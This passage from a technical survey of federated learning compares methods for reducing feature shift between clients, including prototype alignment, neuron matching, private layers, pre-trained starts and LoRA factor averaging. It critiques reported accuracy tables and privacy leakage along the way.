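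**FedPall** (July 2025) adds adversarial training to prototypes. The server trains a small network, the amplifier, to predict which client a feature vector came from. Each client keeps its extractor local and trains it so that the amplifier assigns equal probability to all clients, which removes traces of the client's image style. Since this can also remove class information, a contrastive loss pulls features toward the shared prototype of their own class and away from those of other classes. The server also trains a classifier on features from all clients, and each client then adapts it to local data.

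Zhang and colleagues gave each client images from one source and tested each client on its own source. The table also includes a 2026 method tested on the same benchmarks.

| Method | Office-10 | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 62.5 | 84.9 | 58.7 |
| FedAvg | 42.9 | 85.8 | 42.2 |
| MOON | 37.8 | 84.7 | 47.6 |
| FedProto | 61.4 | 85.9 | 58.4 |
| FedPall | 67.5 | 88.7 | 60.6 |
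| FedCausal-Dyn | 69.0 | 89.3 | 61.3 |

FedPall beats clients training alone by 4.9, 3.8 and 1.9 points. These gains are useful, though a client's own extractor and an adapted classifier naturally do well on the client's own kind of image. FedPall's lead of nearly 25 points over FedAvg on Office-10 is misleading, because FedAvg does far worse there than clients training alone.

**Domain prototypes.** Le and colleagues object that a plain average of class means favours whichever image style most clients have. Their method, I²PFL, weights each client's mean by its squared distance from the plain average. If three clients have means at 0, 0 and 3, the plain average is 1 and the squared distances are 1, 1 and 4. The client with the rare style then gets two thirds of the weight, and the weighted average is 2. A client whose mean is far from the average because it was badly trained would also get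 more weight, since distance doesn't show why a mean is unusual.

I²PFL also has each client blend features of different classes and align its own features with the class means of the blends. Each client does this locally, without a shared target. The server averages the models as in FedAvg.

| Method | Digits | Office-10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.6 | 57.5 | 77.4 |
| Shared prototypes only | 86.1 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
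| Local blending only | 86.8 | 64.1 | 80.7 |
| I²PFL with plain averages | 86.4 | 69.7 | 79.9 |
| I²PFL | 87.3 | 72.8 | 82.3 |

The local part helps more than the shared prototypes on all three datasets, so much of the gain comes from regularizing each client rather than from giving clients a common target. On Office-10, using both adds much more than the sum of their separate gains. I²PFL also outperformed FedAvg by 4.4 to 5.4 points on image styles that no client had.

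FedAvg scored 42.2 percent on PACS in the FedPall experiments and 77.4 percent in these. The two studies differ in their networks, test procedure and number of clients, so their accuracies shouldn't be ranked together.

**FedCausal-Dyn** (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, July 2026) splits each feature vector into a part meant to predict the class and a part meant to capture the client's image style. It computes prototypes only from the class part, uses adversarial training to remove client information from that part, and gives more weight to prototypes from clients with higher validation accuracy. This weighting is nearly the opposite of I²PFL's, which favours unusual clients.

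The reported lead over FedPall is 0.6 to 1.5 points, but there are reasons to doubt it. The baseline results, including standard deviations, match FedPall's published table to the last digit, which new runs wouldn't produce. The four Office-10 scores average 70.04 percent, but the paper reports 68.95, and its averages for the other two datasets are off by smaller amounts. Chen and colleagues also present the method as a response to data that change over time, but all three benchmarks are static. Reliability weighting improved Office-10 accuracy by 0.6 points over equal weights, which is less than the standard deviation between runs.

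### One point for all versions of a class

A sketch of an elephant and a photograph of one differ in ways that may be worth keeping, and a single target per class tells the extractor to discard them. The squared anchor loss makes this explicit. If a client's features $h$ for a class have mean $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h-a\rVert^2=\lVert m-a\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert h-m\rVert^2$$

Minimizing it removes the client's offset from the anchor and also all variation within the class.

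Two experiments support the objection. FedFA's anchor loss lowered accuracy on Mixed Digits when used without calibration, and FedPall's prototype loss without the adversarial part did worse on Office-10 than no extra loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strengthening class information can amplify the differences between clients when the shift is severe.

But full FedFA also has one point per class, and it had the best accuracy on Mixed Digits. So a single target isn't harmful in itself, at least for digits, where style doesn't affect the label. Softer losses are a partial remedy. A contrastive loss only requires features to point more toward their own class's target than toward the others, which leaves room for variation. In the FedCausal-Dyn ablation, it beat a squared distance to the prototype by 1.2 to 2.9 points, though those numbers may not be reliable.

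Another remedy is to use clustering to find several prototypes per class. When Le and colleagues replaced plain averages with clustering, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on Office-10 but only 0.2 on Digits and 0.3 on PACS. If erased differences between styles were the main problem, PACS should have benefited more, since its photographs and sketches differ greatly. But all these experiments measure accuracy on the training classes, and the discarded variation would matter most if someone later used the features for another task.

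### Classes that a client lacks

If a client has no cat images, the cat anchor doesn't directly constrain where its model places cats in feature space. Kim's results with dot-regression showed that a fixed classifier doesn't solve this either.

Shared targets protect the classifier. A fixed classifier can't forget a class, and FedFA's calibration gives every client an example of each class after every batch. This is probably why FedFA keeps its lead under severe label skew even with momentum. Protecting the classifier may also help the features indirectly. For example, if the weight vector for cats stays in place, it keeps pushing images of other classes away from the position reserved for cats.

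Averaged means are weakest for rare classes. If only one client has a class, the shared prototype is just that client's own mean. The experiments with FedPall and I²PFL don't test this, since both methods assume clients have the same classes in the same proportions.

### What the targets reveal

Averaging class means requires clients to share them, which can expose individual images in very small classes. Preset points and fixed classifiers avoid this risk. Zhou and colleagues say FedFA also works with anchors that never change, with a loss of about 2 points. In their ablation, the loss is 2.2 points under label skew or input shift alone but 6.9 under both, so the private version is least attractive when clients differ in both ways.

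Le and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to the class means, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The test doesn't show whether the noise protects anyone's privacy.

FedPall sends far more than class means. For each training image, the client sends $r=\alpha z+(1-\alpha)g$, where $z$ is the image's feature vector, $g$ is the class prototype and $\alpha$ is a random number, and it sets a random subset of the entries to zero. The server knows $g$, and

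$$r-g=\alpha\,(z-g)$$

so on the remaining entries it can see the direction from the prototype to the image's features. Only the distance is hidden. Zhang and colleagues estimated the mutual information that leaks, and it fell from about 3.0 with mixing or masking alone to 2.1 with both. That is a reduction, not an absence. The upload isn't small either. They give an average of 12,122 feature vectors with 2,048 entries each, or 24.8 million numbers, which is about as many as the parameters a FedAvg client would send.

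### Agreement on averages and on individual inputs

Clients can have the same mean feature for every class and still give every image different features. Suppose client $a$ gives two photographs of cats the features (1, 1) and (1, −1), and client $b$ gives them (1, −1) and (1, 1). Both clients have a mean of (1, 0) for the cat class, so FedProto's penalty is zero, but the feature shift for each photograph has length 2.

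A loss on individual images is stricter, but as with MOON, it limits the feature shift only for images that both clients' models map close to the target. A client's model may map an image it wasn't trained on to any point in feature space.

Few of these papers clearly compare several clients' models on the same inputs.

| Source | Comparison of clients' features | Same inputs in both models |
|---|---|---|
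| Zhou and colleagues | Mean distance, every round | Yes |
| Qi and colleagues | CKA between two clients, for two classes | Unclear |
| Dong and colleagues | t-SNE plot of two clients, for two classes | Unclear |
| Le and colleagues | Distance from class means to the shared prototype | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | t-SNE plot only | No |
| Chen and colleagues | t-SNE plot only | No |

For FedPall and FedCausal-Dyn, accuracy is the only quantitative evidence. I²PFL reduces the distance between clients' class means and the shared prototype. This reduction must come from how the clients train, not directly from its weighting rule, because the plain average minimizes the mean squared distance. In the example with means at 0, 0 and 3, the mean squared distance is 2 for the plain average and 3 for the weighted one.

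Qi and colleagues found higher CKA between two clients' features with FedFSA than with an earlier prototype method. They also compared one client's features for airplanes with the other's for birds. CKA matches inputs row by row, so a score between different images has no clear meaning. The scores comparing airplanes with airplanes would be good evidence if both models received the same photographs.

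FedFA's clients produced features for the same samples that were closer together than those of MOON's clients, under both label skew and input shift. If Zhou and colleagues measured distances between raw features, some of the difference could come from FedFA having shorter feature vectors, since its anchors start with length 1 and its anchor loss discourages long vectors. Dividing the distances by the mean feature length would show whether vector length contributes to the difference.

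## Pre-trained starts, matched neurons and private layers

Feature-matching losses and class anchors address the mismatch between clients by changing each client's training objective. Other methods have the server put hidden units in a common order before averaging them, let clients keep some layers out of the average, or start training from weights that need little change.

### Pairing hidden units before averaging

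*Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (Yurochkin, Agarwal et al., 2019) introduced probabilistic federated neural matching (PFNM) for networks with one hidden layer. PFNM describes each hidden unit by a single vector of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. It treats the clients' units as noisy copies of an unknown set of global units and looks for the most probable pairing between the two.

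Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging*, state the problem more generally. Let $w_{kl}$ be the vector for unit $l$ at client $k$, let $\theta_i$ be global unit $i$, and let $c$ be a cost such as the squared distance. The server solves

$$\min_{\pi,\theta}\ \sum_i\sum_{k,l}\pi^k_{li}\,c(w_{kl},\theta_i)\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_i\pi^k_{li}=1,\quad \sum_l\pi^k_{li}=1$$

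where $\pi^k_{li}$ is 1 if the server assigns that unit to global unit $i$ and 0 otherwise. The constraints pair each client's units one-to-one with the global units. With squared distance, the best $\theta_i$ is the mean of the units assigned to it. The server holds all but one client's assignments fixed, finds that client's cheapest pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, and moves on to the next client. In the earlier example of two clients with swapped units, if client A's units serve as the global ones, keeping client B's order costs 12 and swapping it costs 0.

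Under label skew, a client may have a unit unlike any at the other clients. If the unit's best match is worse than a threshold, the server adds a new global unit, with a penalty that grows with the size of the model. PFNM derives the threshold and the penalty from its prior, which also favours global units that many clients already use. If $m$ of $J$ clients already use a global unit, the prior adds $2\log(m/(J-m))$ to the score of a match to it. With ten clients, that is about +4.4 for a unit nine others use and −4.4 for a unit only one other uses.

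Deep networks are harder to match because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next. PFNM worked on a small digit network but failed on VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier. Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues therefore proposed federated matched averaging (FedMA), which matches one layer at a time. The server matches the first layer and sends it back to the clients, which freeze it and retrain the layers above. The process then repeats for the next layer, so a full pass takes one round per layer.

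Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2022) merges trained networks without retraining any layers. Its weight-matching algorithm reorders the units in one layer at a time, holding the other layers fixed, and cycles through the layers until no reordering improves the match. Each step is again an assignment problem. The result may not be the best order overall, since a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3500}$ possible orders.

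### How much reordering happens in one round

PFNM and Git Re-Basin were built for separately trained models, but FedAvg's clients start each round from the same weights. *Fed2* (2021) nevertheless argues that local training can leave the clients' units in very different orders.

A simple calculation suggests that this should be rare. Suppose two units start a distance $D$ apart, and client B moves them while client A leaves them in place. Pairing each unit with its old self remains the best match until B's units have moved toward each other's starting points by more than $D$ in total. Two random weight vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space are about 1.41 times that length apart. If both units move equally, each has to move more than 70 percent of its length toward the other's starting point. Units that start close together can trade places more easily, but averaging two nearly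 identical units does little harm.

In *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of networks from the same random weights, changing only the order of the data. For a network with five hidden layers on MNIST, averaging the pair's weights gave a score of 59.4 percent without weight matching and 96.9 percent with it, the latter about as high as networks trained on their own. Some units must have taken over each other's roles during this long training, despite the common start. But these networks trained to the end without any averaging, whereas federated clients start from random weights only in the first round.

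Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons*, point out that earlier papers asserted reordering without measuring it. To estimate its extent indirectly, they trained clients on nearly even CIFAR-10 data and deliberately shuffled a few units during local training. Accuracy fell to the level of FedAvg at $\alpha=0.1$ when about 3.8 percent of each client's units were out of place. That much reordering would be enough to explain the loss, but the experiment doesn't measure how much actually occurs, because label skew also harms the model in other ways.

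Their method multiplies each unit's output by a fixed number that depends on the unit's position and is the same at every client, so swapping two units changes the network's output. The method typically added one to two points to FedAvg's accuracy. If it prevents most swaps, reordering lowers accuracy by little more than that. The loss is perhaps smaller, because the shared multipliers also make the clients' gradients more alike, which may account for some of the gain.

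FedMA's own results are mixed. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with VGG-9, from results that Li, Xu and colleagues collected.

| Setting | FedAvg | FedMA |
|---|---|---|
| 16 clients, each method's best number of local passes | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| 16 clients, 20 local passes | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| 20 clients, 40 percent active, 40 local passes | 78.3 | 65.0 |

FedMA comes out ahead only with much longer local training, and its best result used 150 passes per round. This fits the calculation above, because longer training gives units more time to change roles. When Li, Xu and colleagues ran FedMA themselves with 40 percent of 16 clients active, it reached only 48.3 percent, and each round took about four hours.

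One of FedMA's illustrations shows filter 0 at one client matched with filter 23 at another, both responding to a horse's legs. This match may not show that training reordered the filters, because Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues ran their baselines without a shared initialization, to imitate models trained in isolation. If the illustrated clients also began from different weights, the two filters were never in matching positions.

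Li, Li and colleagues prevent reordering by freezing the same random subset of weights at every client during local training. Their federated version, FedPFN, draws a new subset each round. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.1$, it raised accuracy from 57.5 to 62.2 percent with a small convolutional network, but only from 50.9 to 51.4 percent with a ResNet. Freezing weights also limits how far clients drift, so even the larger gain may not come from better-aligned units. Matching seems essential for merging models trained separately, but reordering is probably a small part of feature shift in ordinary FedAvg.

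### Layers that clients keep private

FedPer (Arivazhagan et al., 2019) averages the extractor and leaves each client its own classifier. FedRep (Collins et al., 2021) does the same but splits local training into two phases. The client first fits its classifier to the new global extractor, then trains the extractor while holding the classifier fixed.

The first phase matters because averaging changes the features that a private classifier $V_i$ receives. With a linear extractor, client $i$'s scores for $x$ change by $V_i(\bar f(x)-f_i(x))$ when the new average arrives, where $\bar f(x)$ is the average of the clients' features. Refitting the classifier can correct much of this change. But private classifiers also remove a constraint that helps keep the clients' features aligned. If a client's cat features drift toward the direction another client uses for dogs, a shared classifier penalizes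 the drift, while a private one can adapt to it. Feature shift could then build up more easily and make the averaged extractor worse.

FedBN keeps the batch normalization layers private instead. Such a layer subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and spread 1 on hospital A's scans, and mean 10 and spread 2 on hospital B's because B uses a different scanner. If we ignore the learned scale and offset, each hospital's layer maps its own average scan to 0, but A's layer would map B's average scan to 10. FedBN therefore creates feature shift on purpose, giving the same scan different features in the two models so that corresponding scans from the two hospitals can get similar features.

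Subtracting each client's own mean works when only the inputs differ. If client A has only cats and client B only dogs, the subtraction removes part of the difference between the two animals.

*Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser* (Wang, Wang et al., CVPR 2025) divides each convolutional layer into a shared part and a small personal part. The shared part computes a few channels, and the personal part expands each of these into several with operations that need little compute. The server sends each client its own weighted mix of all clients' personal parts, favouring clients with similar parameters. It combines the shared parts so that the resulting update doesn't point against any client's own update. During local training, a penalty also pulls the mean and variance of the personal part's output toward global values.

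They gave each client images in one style and averaged the clients' test accuracies over five runs:

| Method | DomainNet | Office-Caltech10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 53.0 | 62.7 | 57.2 |
| FedAvg | 67.5 | 86.3 | 72.1 |
| FedBN | 72.3 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| Domain Shift Eraser | 74.5 | 91.6 | 82.2 |

FedBN gains 7.4 points over FedAvg on PACS, whose photographs and sketches differ greatly, but less than one point on Office-Caltech10. In Domain Shift Eraser, the rule for combining shared updates matters more than the feature penalty. Removing the rule lowered scores by 1.2 to 3.0 points, while removing the penalty lowered them by 0.3 to 1.2. Testing each client on its own image style favours private layers, and Zhu and colleagues tested private layers this way.

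### Serving a client that never took part

A new client has no private layers. It can compute normalization statistics from unlabelled images, but it needs labelled ones to fit a private classifier. The server could average the existing clients' private layers, but averaging brings back the mismatch those layers were meant to avoid.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this by leaving one client out of training and then adapting the model to it without labels. On DomainNet, FedBN scored 54.9 percent on the left-out clients and FedAvg scored 52.7, a smaller gap than FedBN's 4.7-point lead on participating clients. Domain Shift Eraser scored 53.2 percent before adaptation and 56.9 after, so most of its advantage also depends on having images from the new client.

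On Office-Caltech10, the corresponding scores are 67.0 percent for FedAvg, 66.6 for FedBN and 75.5 for the adapted Domain Shift Eraser, but they are weak evidence. All the scores for one of the dataset's four image sources are multiples of 1/15, which suggests a test set of just 15 images. If so, the gap between 80.0 and 93.3 percent on that source is a difference of two images.

### Pre-trained starts

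Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that starting from pre-trained weights greatly reduced the accuracy lost at each averaging step. But clients' features can still differ, as Chan and colleagues found in 2023 when they measured similarity with CKA. Some clients had dissimilar deep features even in vision transformers that had apparently started from pre-trained weights.

Li, Li and colleagues made a wider comparison, but it dates from 2024 and did not include label skew. They trained several copies of a network from the same starting weights, varying only the randomness of training, and then averaged the copies once.

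| Networks | Start | Dataset | Mean individual accuracy | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small CNNs | Random | CIFAR-10 | 63.1 | 21.3 |
| Two ResNet18s | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 65.3 | 11.9 |
| Five vision transformers | CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 97.4 |
| Five vision transformers | CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 64.8 | 62.1 |

The transformers averaged well, and on CIFAR-10 the average beat the individual models. Averaging the ResNets dropped their accuracy almost to chance. The individual ResNets' accuracy was suspiciously low, since Turazza and colleagues reached 86.1 percent with a simple classifier on a *frozen* pre-trained ResNet-18. Fine-tuning had probably overwritten much of what the networks learned in pre-training. A pre-trained start seems to help only as long as the fine-tuned model stays close to it.

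A new classifier with random weights can undo some of that benefit in the first round. Clients can avoid this by training the classifier before the extractor, as Ren and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments.

Li, Li and colleagues had clients fine-tune RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer language model, on three tasks with repeated averaging. On the combined test set, FedAvg scored 77.7 percent and FedPFN 82.7. Some harmful divergence therefore seems to remain, but the experiment can't show whether the cause is misaligned units, ordinary overfitting or conflicts between the tasks.

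### Low-rank adapters

Suppose two clients train LoRA corrections $BA$ to the same frozen layer. If the layer receives the same input $x$ at both clients, its outputs differ by

$$(B_aA_a-B_bA_b)\,x$$

so the features still shift whenever the products differ. The low rank does confine the shift. With rank 8 and 768 outputs, the difference between two clients lies in at most 16 of 768 directions at that layer. Later layers can spread it further.

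LoRA clients can compute identical features from mismatched factors, so comparing features can't reveal the error that averaging the factors introduces. Suppose one client has $B=A=1$ and another has $B=A=-1$. The correction $BA$ is 1 for both, so their features are identical for every input. But the averaged factors are both 0, which removes the correction. The randomly rotated factors in the 2026 *FedRot-LoRA* experiments were a large-scale case of this. Finding no feature shift between LoRA clients therefore doesn't show that averaging their factors is safe.

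The server could average the products $BA$ instead, which is exact for that layer. But the average of ten rank-8 corrections can have rank 80, so it may not fit in one client's adapter. The server would then have to send a larger correction or discard part of it.

### Clients with different architectures

Clients with different hardware may need networks of different sizes. If one network produces 256 features and another 512, the difference $f_a(x)-f_b(x)$ is undefined. CKA can still compare the two models, but a high score doesn't give the server a way to combine them.

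*FedIN* (Chan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lets clients use ResNets with 10 to 26 layers. Each network has an extractor (the early layers), a middle part and a classifier. Clients upload one batch of paired features, the middle part's input $s_{\text{in}}$ and output $s_{\text{out}}$. Other clients then train their own middle parts to turn $s_{\text{in}}$ into $s_{\text{out}}$, using the squared error. The server also averages whichever layers the networks have in common.

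On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and $\alpha=0.5$, adding or removing parts of FedIN gave these accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FedAvg on shared layers | 66.2 |
| With paired features only | 66.4 |
| With a penalty on parameter movement only | 72.0 |
| FedIN, with both | 75.9 |

The paired features added almost nothing without the penalty. Chan, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on local data. Coordinate mismatch may also contribute, because a client can learn a useful mapping from another client's pair only if both extractors express their features along similar axes, and the penalty keeps the extractors from drifting apart. FedIN clients had higher CKA in the last stage than FedAvg clients, which fits either explanation. The method also sends features of individual images to other clients, which reveal more than class means do.

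In split federated learning, each client runs only the first layers and sends the resulting features to the server, which runs the rest. *When Is Shallow Enough?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets each client choose its own split depth. Its method, FedSGA, estimates the probability $r$ that the shallowest split is good enough. The estimate rises when shallow features point toward the shared class prototypes, and falls when those features, or a few private parameters that track local training, are still changing from round to round. With $K$ possible depths, the client picks depth $\lceil K(1-r+0.1)\rceil$, limited to between 1 and $K$. For example, with $K=4$, $r=0.9$ gives depth 1, the shallowest, and $r=0.5$ gives depth 3.

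The server then receives features from different depths. It averages each set over image positions and passes the result through a small network that also receives a code for the depth. A loss pulls the output toward the prototype of the image's class. On CIFAR-100 at $\alpha=0.1$, FedSGA with a ResNet-18 reached 55.8 percent accuracy, compared with 47.2 for MultiSFL, the best competing method, and 35.2 for FedAvg. Removing any one of its three main components, including this conversion network, lowered accuracy by 4.4 to 8.4 points.

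The code identifies the depth but not the client. If two clients split at the same depth but use different feature axes, the server applies the same conversion to both and can't undo the difference. The published algorithm also never averages the clients' layers, so nothing resets their features to a common state each round. Only the prototypes and the gradients from the shared server model keep the clients' features aligned. Yuan and colleagues report accuracy and computing requirements, but they don't report how far apart the clients' converted features are for the same image.

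Clients' inputs can also differ in format, for example when hospitals record different measurements. *Personalised Federated Learning On Heterogeneous Feature Spaces* (Rakotomamonjy, Vono and colleagues, 2023) gives each client its own function that maps its data into a common space. For each class, the clients share a Gaussian anchor, and each client trains its function so that its mapped data match the anchor's mean and covariance. With one feature, the penalty is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so a client with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 has a penalty of $9+1=10$ against an anchor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlike FedFA's single points, these anchors allow variation within a class. But when formats differ, the same input can't pass through two clients' models, so feature shift can't be defined as a difference on the same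 input, and only the feature distributions can be compared.
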